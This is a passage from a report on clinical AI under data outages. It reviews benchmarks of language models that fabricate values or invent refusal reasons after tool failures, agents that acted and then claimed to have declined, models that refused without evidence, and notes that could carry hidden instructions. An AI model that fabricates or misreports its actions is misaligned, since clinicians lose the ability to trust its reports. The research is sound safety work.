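For *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote questions about fictional internal systems, including a medical results system. Each question asked for an exact value, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin, and the model's tool always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or withheld the value but invented a reason, such as a privacy policy. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

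| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated information | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the reply cut off | 3.5% |

The model reported the failure accurately whenever the tool did. This is an old model, but the problem also appeared in three others.

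The 8.1% for empty results is probably too optimistic for allergies. An empty haemoglobin result is obviously a fault because every patient has a haemoglobin level, but an empty allergy result can look like a patient with no allergies.

Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% (from 97 to 6 of the 688 questions) when one sentence added to the prompt required the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The model's statement was accurate at least 99.7% of the time, so a simple program could read it and block the answer when it says "FAILED".

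The wording of the tool's reply also matters. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a Wikipedia index the passages that answered 557 general-knowledge questions, then varied what the search tool returned. The percentages below are averages for two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, calculated from the published results.

| What the search tool returned | Model declined to answer |
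|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 21% |
| The same passages under a low-confidence warning | 24% |
| An empty list | 70% |
| An explanation that it found nothing reliable | 76% |
| The explanation, plus advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 89% |

The warning barely helped, so a notice that "results may be out of date" above yesterday's lactate might not help much either. It's safer for the tool to leave the current value empty and return yesterday's result in a separate field with its timestamp.

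Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, declined only 3% of the time after the explanation, and 17% when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told them to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence. They mostly answered from memory and were often right, because they had learned many of these facts in training. They can't have learned a particular patient's allergies, so they might decline more often in a hospital. But a hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model will respond to a failure notice the way the old one did.

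### Missing and conflicting records

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with paired questions about real hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. The records support an answer to the first question in each pair, but the second changes one condition so that they don't. The model must then return "NULL" and show evidence from its queries that explains why the question can't be answered.

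One question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. A wrong answer reported a dose given at 09:00, but the high potassium result was from 10:00 and the record contained no insulin dose after that.

The table shows success rates on 1,008 pairs. The last column is for a prompt with added instructions to check the evidence.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable, with added instructions |
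|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 7.6% |

Stronger models now exist, but two findings are likely to remain relevant. First, a model can refuse often without recognising that information is missing. GPT-4.1 returned "NULL" for 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but only 35.3% of those replies had adequate evidence. Second, models can be inconsistent. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 82.4% of questions, but succeeded all four times on only 44.5%.

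Training helped much more than instructions. One small model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 12.1% to 70.4% on answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unanswerable ones.

However, this kind of training could backfire in an outage. The benchmark's database is complete by definition, so finding no insulin dose after 10:00 is good evidence that the record contains none. During downtime, a nurse may have given insulin at 10:15 and written it on paper. An assistant that searched carefully and reported "no insulin given after the high potassium" would pass the benchmark but mislead the doctor. The assistant also needs to check whether the medication feed was working at 10:15.

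### What "not measured" means to a model

A language model can also estimate a patient's risk directly from a list of results, but informative missingness then becomes a problem. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi asked Qwen3 models of four sizes to estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary-care patients from the first 48 hours of laboratory results.

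The researchers measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693. These are the results for the model with 14 billion parameters:

| How the prompt treated missing tests | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.533 |
| Marked them "Not measured" | 0.534 |
| Also asked the model to consider what the gaps might mean | 0.568 |
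| Instead explained how the gaps relate to the outcome | 0.426 |

The label alone had almost no effect, but the explanation, which included the idea that doctors omit tests when a patient is stable, improved the predictions of all four models.

In a laboratory outage, the same explanation would mislead a language model just as a missingness indicator misleads a prediction model. The label would also be wrong if the laboratory had measured a lactate but couldn't deliver the result, whereas "Ordered at 01:30, result not received" would be accurate.

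A hospital can change a prompt in minutes, without rebuilding the model. The incident flag that staff set during an attack could automatically replace the usual explanation with one about the outage. The idea is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Hospitals can't rely on users to say how an assistant should handle missing information. Yeh and colleagues found that only 12,164 of the 80,465 tasks given to Scout (15.1%) included such instructions, according to an automatic classifier whose accuracy they did not formally measure. For the other 85%, Scout's design determined how it handled gaps. One user who did give instructions asked for "N/A" in any field Scout couldn't find, but "N/A" doesn't distinguish a test that nobody did from a result that failed to load.

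### Blank and damaged images

Some assistants also read scans and photographs, and a failing imaging feed could send them a damaged or blank file. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested this with MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images. They selected images the model had interpreted correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was completely black. They ran each step with and without an "I don't know" option, and the results below are from the runs with that option.

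When given a black image, MedGemma diagnosed the same precancerous skin condition in all 346 skin cases and answered yes or no to 113 of 128 radiology questions. It declined to answer in all 256 eye cases when "I don't know" was the last option in the list, but it never declined when the researchers moved that option to the beginning or the middle, so its apparently safe response depended on the layout of the question.

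Hao and Floresca had planned to study two other models, but these gave nearly the same response to almost every image, even undamaged ones.

A simple program can check the pixels for a black image first, so the model doesn't need to recognise one. Partial damage is harder to catch. At the point where MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers fell to what a fixed guess would achieve, the model still gave an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of image and damage.

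### What a tool should return

Each tool should return the value, its source, when it was recorded, and the status of the feed, so that the assistant can tell whether data is absent or the feed has failed. The table shows three replies to the allergy query.

| Field | Patient has no known allergies | Nobody has recorded any allergy information | Allergy feed is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "No known drug allergies" | Empty | Unavailable |
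| Source | Admission nurse's entry | Allergy list, no entries | Allergy list, not reached |
| Time recorded | 08:15 today | None | Unknown |
| Feed status | Working, updated 08:40 | Working, updated 08:40 | Failed, last update 02:10 |
| What the assistant can report | No known allergies, as recorded at 08:15 | No allergy information on record | Allergies could not be checked |

The tool should also return the search terms it used and indicate whether the list is complete. This would help expose a search for the wrong word or a reply cut off at 1,000 records.

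The most dangerous queries therefore need a strict rule. The assistant may report "no known allergies" only if it can cite an entry that records this, never because the allergy list is empty. A separate program can enforce the rule and display a fixed notice when the feed is down, so that safety doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answer. The feed status should come from the hospital's monitoring system, not from the text of the notes, where someone could hide a false status message or other instructions. As with the incident flag, the program should assume the feed is down if it can't read the status.

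The timing of these checks also matters. In May 2026, Scout's developers found that one of its search components could fail after it had started to return evidence. The evidence check had already run by then, so Scout could in principle have written an answer without supporting evidence. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

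This design depends on how well the system detects failures. Chandradevan and colleagues tested a simple detector that used search scores to estimate whether a search had failed, with false alarms limited to about 5%. It caught only 16% of unanswerable questions in one dataset and 37% in the other. Hospitals often have an easier task, because a feed's missing heartbeat signal or old timestamp can directly show that the feed is dead. But a feed that has been tampered with or is missing a few entries could still be marked "working".

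### When to ask, defer or stop

Some assistants can also take actions, such as placing orders or sending messages. These assistants need to check for problems before they act, since a warning afterwards may come too late.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of non-clinical tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the model should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models averaged about 56% when a critical tool failed and 28% when sources conflicted, so conflicting evidence seems to be the harder problem.

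Models usually had the information they needed. When a problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned evidence of it. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the model took the action and then claimed to have declined. A clinical equivalent would be an assistant that orders penicillin and then writes that it can't proceed without an allergy check. To prevent this, the ordering software should block the order until someone has confirmed the patient's allergies.

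An assistant that doesn't act or answer can ask for more information or defer to a clinician, and models differ widely in which they choose. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic cases, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. In each of the resulting 200 situations, the models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or defer. At least one model chose differently from the others in 137 of the 200. With all the evidence available, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more in 50%.

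The study has no correct answer for when a model should ask, so it can't show which model behaved best. But it suggests that replacing one model with another could sharply change the number of questions staff receive.

Asking also helped less than one might expect. Qwen diagnosed correctly 44% of the time after receiving an item it had chosen and 38% of the time after receiving a randomly chosen one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and Wu also compared this version of Qwen with one that could only diagnose or abstain. Asking and deferring avoided 14 of that version's 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. It also led to some new errors, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

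During an outage, every question the assistant asks goes to staff who are already working on paper. As with Chow's rule, whether a check is worthwhile depends on the work it takes and the harm it could prevent. Suppose the allergy feed is down for 100 patients, 10 of whom are allergic to penicillin, and doctors plan to give penicillin to 20 of the 100. Asking about only those 20 takes 20 conversations instead of 100, and should find about two patients who need a different drug now, if allergies are as common among them as among the other 80. For the other 80, the assistant can write "allergies not checked" in its summaries until someone plans to prescribe.

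A deferral should include a specific task, because the reader is often the clinician who asked the question. "Phone the laboratory for the 01:30 lactate" is more useful than "consult a clinician". The assistant also needs somewhere to store the reply. Scout kept no memory between tasks during the study, so an assistant with the same design could send five doctors to ask the same patient about penicillin.

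## Working with reduced data: fallback models and simpler scores

When a feed fails, a hospital may not have to choose between a model's usual output and no output at all. It may be able to switch to something simpler that doesn't need the lost data. Engineers call this graceful degradation, and it requires three conditions:

1. Somebody measured the reduced performance beforehand.
2. The screen tells users that performance is reduced, and by how much.
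3. A written rule states what triggers the switch.

A model that just keeps running meets none of these requirements. When the teaching model ran with normal values substituted for both blood results, nobody had tested its accuracy without blood tests, the screen looked the same as before, and the system had no way to switch to a fallback.

### Four options

| Option | What it needs | What it survives | Known accuracy |
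|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Every feed | Only the gaps its developers tested | Usually measured with working feeds |
| Model validated on fewer inputs | Some feeds, such as vital signs | Loss of the feeds it doesn't use | Known only if developers tested it separately |
| Score calculated by hand | A nurse and bedside equipment | Loss of the EHR, the laboratory and the network | Good in ordinary operation, less certain in an outage |
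| No score | Clinical judgement | Loss of every feed | Seldom measured |

A model with fewer inputs needs its own plan for alerts. In the teaching example, a model that uses only vital signs gives its highest risk, 29%, to patients with both a fast heart rate and low blood pressure. At the usual 30% threshold, it would never alert. But under the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, a 29% risk justifies a bedside check, so the hospital could use this model to decide which patients nurses check first.

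The best-known score that nurses can calculate by hand is the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. It gives points for seven observations:

| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (standard scale) | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
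| Receiving extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient with a total of 5 or more needs an urgent review, and one with 7 or more needs an emergency response. Suppose the teaching patient has a pulse of 118, a systolic blood pressure of 96 and a breathing rate of 22, with everything else normal. The score is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the nurse calls a doctor without waiting for blood results. A patient whose only abnormal findings are in the blood would score 0.

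In ordinary use, the original score predicts death within 24 hours with an AUC of around 0.9. Studies usually calculate the score by computer from complete observations, so busy nurses calculating it on paper may get worse results. A partial total is especially risky because incomplete sets of vital signs are more likely than complete ones to contain a value that should trigger an alert, as Clifton and colleagues found.

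### What a fallback costs in accuracy

In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) describe a system that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. One neural network reads vital signs, another reads clinical notes, and a logistic regression combines their estimates. If the vital signs or the notes are missing, the system uses the other network's estimate alone.

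Only about 11% of the patients died, so the study's main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This is roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the alert threshold varies from strict to lenient. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about the same as the death rate, here 0.11. These are the results for 2,448 patients in MIMIC-III:

| Data available | AUPRC (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
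|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and notes | 0.565 | 0.891 | 0.067 |
| Notes only | 0.473 | 0.873 | 0.072 |
| Vital signs only | 0.456 | 0.854 | 0.075 |

Losing one type of data therefore lowers the AUPRC by 0.09 to 0.11, or between a sixth and a fifth. Some of this loss arises because the researchers adjusted each network's probabilities to match actual death rates before using it alone. Their method can give many patients the same risk, which makes the ranking less precise. Without the adjustment, the AUPRC was 0.526 for notes alone and 0.485 for vital signs alone.

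The notes network needed the correction, though. Without it, the network's Brier score was 0.105, slightly worse than the 0.098 from predicting an 11% risk for everyone. A hospital could use the unadjusted estimates to rank patients and the adjusted ones to show each patient's risk.

The fallback also loses a useful warning, because staff with only one type of data can't see when the two networks disagree. For 16% of patients, one network indicated a high risk and the other a low one. About 28% of these patients died, accounting for roughly 41% of all deaths. In 360 of the 394 cases, the high rating came from the notes network, so these patients would look safer if the notes were missing. However, some of those high ratings were false alarms, because the unadjusted notes network overestimated risk.

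The study meets the first condition for graceful degradation, at least for a complete loss of one data type in old records from one hospital. But it simulated the loss by marking the data as missing, so it did not test what would trigger the fallback. In normal use, the software fills gaps in vital signs with the last recorded value or a normal value, such as a heart rate of 86. If the feed froze after 30 hours, the vital-signs network could keep producing estimates from copied values without the fallback ever starting.

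The two data types may also fail together, because hospitals often keep both in the EHR. Even the "vital signs" include glucose and blood pH, which a laboratory outage could remove.

*Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (Ahmed, 2026) describes CALIBRA, an asthma model that handles missing data without a separate fallback. It gives a missing data stream a weight of zero and shares that weight among the remaining streams. If every changing input is missing, it keeps predicting from fixed facts about the patient and "increases uncertainty", though Ahmed doesn't report by how much.

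CALIBRA may not signal uncertainty when a patient has no current data. It uses conformal prediction, and abstains when its set of possible answers includes both "attack" and "no attack". Ahmed set the error rate at 10% and calibrated the method on 690 periods, of which 12.5%, or about 86, preceded an attack. That rate allows 69 errors, so the method could omit "attack" from the set in up to 69 of those 86 cases and still meet its target. A patient with no current data would probably get a risk close to the average of 12% and a set containing only "no attack", which would look like a confident answer.

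This is an inference from the published design, and Ahmed tested CALIBRA only on simulated data for 200 patients. If the software does produce a wider range when data is lost, like the "12% to 50%" in the teaching example, that is still the right response. Ahmed also recommends warnings about data quality and a policy on when someone must take a measurement by hand, which would partly meet the second and third conditions.

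### The case for failing closed

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes software that sorts patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, into critical, urgent and routine. No one has used it with patients. After a fallback performed badly, Bayizere argues for failing closed, which means stopping output, with a notice, when the conditions for safe output are not met.

In an early version, a simple keyword matcher took over whenever no model was configured. In testing, it caught only a small minority of critical cases and sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere removed the matcher. Now, if the model is missing, can't classify a message or takes too long, staff receive an error telling them to triage the patient themselves, and the software adds nothing to the queue.

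The evidence is thin. Bayizere gives no error rates and marks them as not reproducible, because the project never saved the script that calculated them. No clinician has checked the urgency labels, and the project's main evaluation set contains 17,942 messages built from only nine sentences. The keyword matcher was a poor example of graceful degradation because it was used without proven accuracy and gave no sign that it was less reliable. Its failure is a good argument against untested fallbacks, but a weaker one against a fallback that meets all three conditions.

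The argument for using a fallback has four premises:

1. **The remaining data still contain useful information.** This was true of the intensive-care model, but much less so of the keywords.
2. **Developers measured the fallback on similar patients.** An attack that diverts ambulances can make this less true.
3. **Users allow for the lower accuracy.** Automation bias makes this doubtful, even if the screen displays a warning.
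4. **Staff would do worse without it.** This depends on how many staff are available and what else they can use.

The argument for failing closed also has four:

1. **The fallback misses seriously ill patients.** Every model misses some, so the question is how many.
2. **Staff pay less attention to patients with a low rating.** In Bayizere's words, "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged".
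3. **When the output stops, staff notice and assess patients themselves.** They may not. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more necessary treatments when the AI abstained than when they had no AI. KinyaMed adds a further risk, because a patient whose message fails is in no queue unless someone acts on the error.
4. **Staff have time for those assessments.** In a long outage, they may not.

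A simple calculation can combine these premises. Let *s* be the share of seriously ill patients that staff find without the software, *f* the share that the fallback flags, and *r* the share that staff still find among the patients it doesn't flag. If staff act on every flag, they find

f + (1 − f) × r

of the seriously ill patients with the fallback, and *s* without it. The fallback is better when

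f > (s − r) / (1 − r)

The table applies this to some invented numbers.

| Situation | s | r | The fallback must flag more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have time, but partly trust low ratings | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Staff are overstretched | 50% | 40% | 17% |
| Nobody checks patients with a low rating | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| The software hides low ratings, and staff ignore their absence | 70% | 70% | 0% |

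The same fallback can therefore be harmful on a well-staffed day but useful on an understaffed night. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which take staff away from other patients. Including them would raise every figure in the last column.

The last row suggests a compromise in which the fallback may raise an alert but never reassure. The screen would show its alerts and mark every other patient "not assessed". KinyaMed already has a layer of rules designed to raise a patient's urgency but not lower it, though the layer's list of terms is empty because no clinician has approved one.

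For sepsis alerts on a ward, a one-way fallback seems reasonable because nurses measure vital signs anyway and can calculate NEWS2 for everyone else. An allergy check should fail closed because staff can ask the patient, and a false "no known allergies" would remove their reason to ask. KinyaMed is closer to the third row of the table. Its ratings determine who is seen first, often before anyone has examined the patient, so a fallback would have to be about as good as a nurse.

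Failing closed also depends on detecting the failure. Bayizere found that KinyaMed's model could load without its tokenizer, the component that converts text into units the model can read. The model then treated every word as unknown but still returned normal-looking probabilities. A rule that stops the software when it "can't classify" would not catch this. The project's testing tool now checks the vocabulary size and the share of unknown words.

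### Could robust training make fallbacks unnecessary?

Hospitals would not need a fallback if developers could build a model that tolerated any change in its data. Early attempts to build one focused on gradual changes. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 and found that dataset shift lowered the AUC of a sepsis model by up to 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss about one more case.

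The researchers then tested several training methods designed to find patterns that stay the same over time. These did no better overall than ordinary training on data from the same years. Adding newer data to ordinary training raised the AUC by up to 0.049, but a hospital can't collect new outcomes and rebuild a model in the first hours of an attack.

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports better results for larger models that first learned general patterns from the records of up to 1.8 million patients. On tasks where performance declined, the best type lost an average of 3% of its AUC after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a simpler model. This is a real improvement, but slow changes in care are very different from the sudden loss of a data feed.

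A more relevant method is modality dropout, in which developers hide whole types of data at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. *ECG-R1* (2026) describes a model that reads heart tracings both as signals and as images. This training improved its accuracy without the images by 24 times as much as it reduced its accuracy on complete data. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) found that hiding too little data leaves the model unprepared, while hiding too much leaves it too little to learn from.

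Models that perform equally well at first can degrade by different amounts as more data goes missing. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) compared several methods on MIMIC-III as the rate of missing data types rose from 56% to 90%. One method's AUPRC fell from 0.672 to 0.624, while another's fell from the same starting point to only 0.659.

Modality dropout has a drawback if ordinary gaps are informative. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites an argument by Sperrin and colleagues that developers should train a model on the same kind of missing data it will encounter in use. A hospital model encounters both ordinary gaps and outages. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, those without a lactate result had a 1.3% risk of sepsis in normal operation and a 5.0% risk in a complete laboratory outage.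 If developers hid half of the lactate results at random during training, the model would learn a risk of 3.4% for patients without a result, which is too high on a normal day and too low in an outage.

The solution is to add an input that indicates whether the feed is working. The model can then learn both risks, but like a separate fallback, it needs a reliable signal that the feed has failed. Developers also have to measure its accuracy without the feed, and users still need to know that accuracy is reduced. Robust training could replace a separate fallback model, but the three conditions would still apply. It also can't recover the information in a lost lactate result.

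### What device makers must plan for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical AI that counts as a medical device, which excludes some decision-support software. US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends specifying how well each component can work after losing contact with the rest of the system, including for long periods. For a prediction model, a useful specification would list each data feed and the model's measured accuracy without it. The guidance is not binding, but makers who ignore it may find it harder to get a device approved.

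Guidance specific to AI is less settled. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices to explain a model's inputs, performance and limitations. The final version is on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority group of planned guidance. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, which would include some language-model assistants. The paper requests comments on risk assessment, testing and monitoring but creates no new duties.

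Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Makers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to faults within it or in its surroundings. They must also protect it against attempts to manipulate its data or output. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a fallback model and software that fails closed could both qualify. It doesn't explicitly require makers to state how accurate the system is when a particular feed is missing.

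These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that was in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), moved the date for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among those products. AI devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them, as most must be, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Makers must meet the AI Act as well as the existing device rules, which already require them to limit the risks from a single fault.

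The details could still change. Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device rules, and that in December 2025 it proposed making the device rules the main framework for AI devices. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Until a robustness standard appears, makers have no official test of whether a fallback satisfies Article 15.

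## Downtime procedures: switching the model off, working without it and switching it back on

When software falls back to a simpler score or stops producing output, staff have to take over at least part of its work. Hospitals prepare for this with a downtime procedure, a written plan for treating patients while some or all computer systems are unavailable. A plan that covers only the EHR may include instructions for ordering drugs on paper but no warning that the sepsis alerts have stopped.

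### What a downtime procedure contains

The plan states who can declare downtime and on what grounds. The Joint Commission's *Preserving patient safety after a cyberattack* (2023) describes a three-tier system from Massachusetts General Hospital. A small team, which might include the on-call IT and hospital administrators and the nursing supervisor, judges how serious the problem is. If necessary, it calls in a larger team from departments such as the laboratory and pharmacy. For a major disruption, it activates the hospital's emergency plan.

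**Roles.** ONC advises hospitals to decide in advance who will lead the clinical response and who will lead the technical one. The Greater New York Hospital Association's *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* also suggests "cyber champions", staff in each department who pass information between their colleagues and an overloaded IT team.

**Paper forms** work best if they follow the layout of the electronic forms that staff already know. One Boston-area hospital keeps them on each unit in a "downtime code cart", according to the Joint Commission. Such a cart can have a break-away lock, so anyone can see whether it needs restocking.

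Staff need to know how to open the read-only backup copy of the record, which may have a different password. Parkview Health, an American hospital group, keeps a copy outside its own network that clinicians can open on a phone, according to *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* in Becker's Hospital Review. The copy updates in near real time, which keeps it current, but a false value in the main record could soon reach it too.

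**Runners** are staff who carry specimens, drugs and results by hand when the pneumatic tubes and networks fail. They check at least two identifiers, such as name and date of birth, before handing anything over.

**Drills.** ONC recommends at least one unannounced drill a year.

Advice varies widely on how long an outage hospitals should prepare for. ONC recommends keeping enough paper forms in each patient area for at least eight hours, while the Joint Commission recommends preparing for four weeks or longer without critical technology. A hospital that stocks eight hours of forms can follow both recommendations only if it can print or buy more without its network.

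### What the US rules and guidance cover

The contingency-plan rule in HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy and security of health data, requires hospitals to have plans for backing up data, recovering lost data and continuing critical operations in an emergency. It also covers testing those plans and ranking applications by importance. The rule doesn't name AI, but it applies to any system that holds identifiable patient data electronically, including an AI tool.

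ONC's guide is for self-assessment, and following it doesn't guarantee compliance with HIPAA. None of its 13 recommended practices mentions AI, but two pieces of its advice would be easy to extend to cover it. The guide recommends keeping a list of all connections between systems and reviewing it every six to twelve months. A hospital could add a column for the AI models that depend on each connection, so that staff can look up which models to distrust when a connection fails. The guide also recommends telling users when a connection to a clinical system isn't working properly, for example with an alert on the login page.

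The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and in 2023 its standards required them to assess their vulnerability to hazards, including human-caused ones such as cyberattacks. They also needed plans for continuing operations and recovering from disasters, a training programme, and a yearly evaluation of their emergency preparations. Hospitals don't have to follow the alert's more detailed suggestions, such as the downtime carts. Its list of services to keep running includes the pharmacy, laboratory, radiology and blood bank. The alert also stresses software that checks doses, allergies and drug interactions, but doesn't list prediction models or language-model assistants.

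Sittig and Singh, who also wrote the ransomware advice described earlier, have published separate guidance that names AI, which UTHealth Houston announced in *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* (2024). They recommend that hospitals give authorised staff written instructions for turning off an AI system at any hour, and the authority to do so. They also recommend procedures for doing the work that depends on the system while it is off.

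### Switching the model off

Hospitals seem to be adopting this idea. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, September 2026) reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now want the off switch designed before a tool launches. UCHealth, a Colorado health system, has an immediate off switch for its AI agents, according to an article on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The agents mainly do administrative work and can't place orders.

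An off switch is of limited use if staff have to wait hours for permission to use it. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, give a timed account of the CrowdStrike outage at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina:

| Time on 19 July 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:30 | First reports of crashed computers |
| 01:38 | IT staff receive the first escalation |
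| 03:40 | The IT executive on call learns of the problem |
| 05:30 | The command centre opens |

The EHR itself kept working, and the account doesn't describe any AI failure. But if a model that recalculated every 15 minutes had been faulty, and only the executive could have switched it off, it would have produced eight more rounds of scores after the first reports. Dennis and colleagues call the late notification a missed opportunity.

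A simple calculation shows how strong a suspicion should be before someone switches a model off. Let *p* be the probability that its data are unreliable, *H* the harm from an hour of misleading output and *L* the harm from an hour without good output. Switching off is better when

pH > (1 − p)L

which means when *p* is greater than L / (L + H). If misleading output is four times as harmful as no output, the threshold is 20%, so staff should switch the model off even though its data are probably fine. The true ratio is unknown and will vary. On an understaffed night, losing good alerts does more harm, which raises the threshold.

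One person on every shift, such as the IT lead on call or the nursing supervisor, should have the authority to switch a model off without asking an executive. Turning it back on is less urgent and could require both a clinical and a technical lead to agree. This difference in urgency also affects how hospitals rank their software. Sittig and Singh suggest sorting applications by how much downtime is acceptable, from none to a week. A sepsis model might only need to be restored within a day, but staff still need to be able to switch it off within minutes.

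The off switch has to work during an attack, so it shouldn't depend on the hospital's main network or email. If a vendor hosts the model, staff need a phone number that someone answers at night. They also need to know what happens to equipment the AI controls when it is switched off. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association gave the example of an algorithm running a patient's ventilator, and said a doctor needs to know how to hit the "off" switch. Turning off that algorithm must leave the ventilator running under manual control.

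### Telling "no alert" from "no monitoring"

Suppose that 5% of the patients on a ward are developing sepsis, and that a working model alerts for 80% of them and for 10% of the others. If a patient has no alert, the probability of sepsis is

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.2%

When the model is off, no patient has an alert, and the risk for a patient without one is 5%, about four times as high as when the model is on. Clinicians won't learn to notice the difference from experience. If the model is off 1% of the time and nothing on the screen shows it, the average risk for a patient without an alert is still 1.2%. Clinicians are therefore right to be reassured by the absence of an alert on almost every shift, and they can tell that the model is off only if they see a notice.

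A useful notice would read: "Sepsis monitoring OFF since 02:10. The system is not scoring any patient on this ward. Calculate early warning scores by hand. Next update at 04:00." It should appear wherever the score normally does, including patient lists, individual charts and phones. The old score should disappear, because a clinician may read the number and miss the warning beside it. The notice should include the instruction to calculate scores by hand, because an abstention notice alone can mislead clinicians, as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

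Each score can carry an expiry time that the screen checks against its own clock. If no new score arrives in time, the screen replaces the old one with "not monitored". This way, the notice appears even if the attack has cut the connection and the hospital can't send a message to each screen. Systems that alert only by phone or pager need a different solution, such as a test message at the start of each shift, so that staff notice if it doesn't arrive.

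Someone should also tell the wards directly. At ECU Health, clinical informaticists, who work between the wards and the IT department, phoned every unit manager or charge nurse. They later put sticky notes on broken computers to show that they had been reported. A sticky note reading "no sepsis alerts" would work equally well on a screen frozen on an old score.

### Taking over the model's work

Each AI tool needs a list of the tasks that staff have stopped doing because the software does them, and the table gives some examples. The Greater New York Hospital Association's toolkit recommends similar measures for drug checks, laboratory results and heart monitors. The other rows extend the approach to AI.

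| What the software did | Who takes over | How |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of sepsis or deterioration | Ward nurses | Early warning scores on paper, with a charge nurse reviewing all patients at set times |
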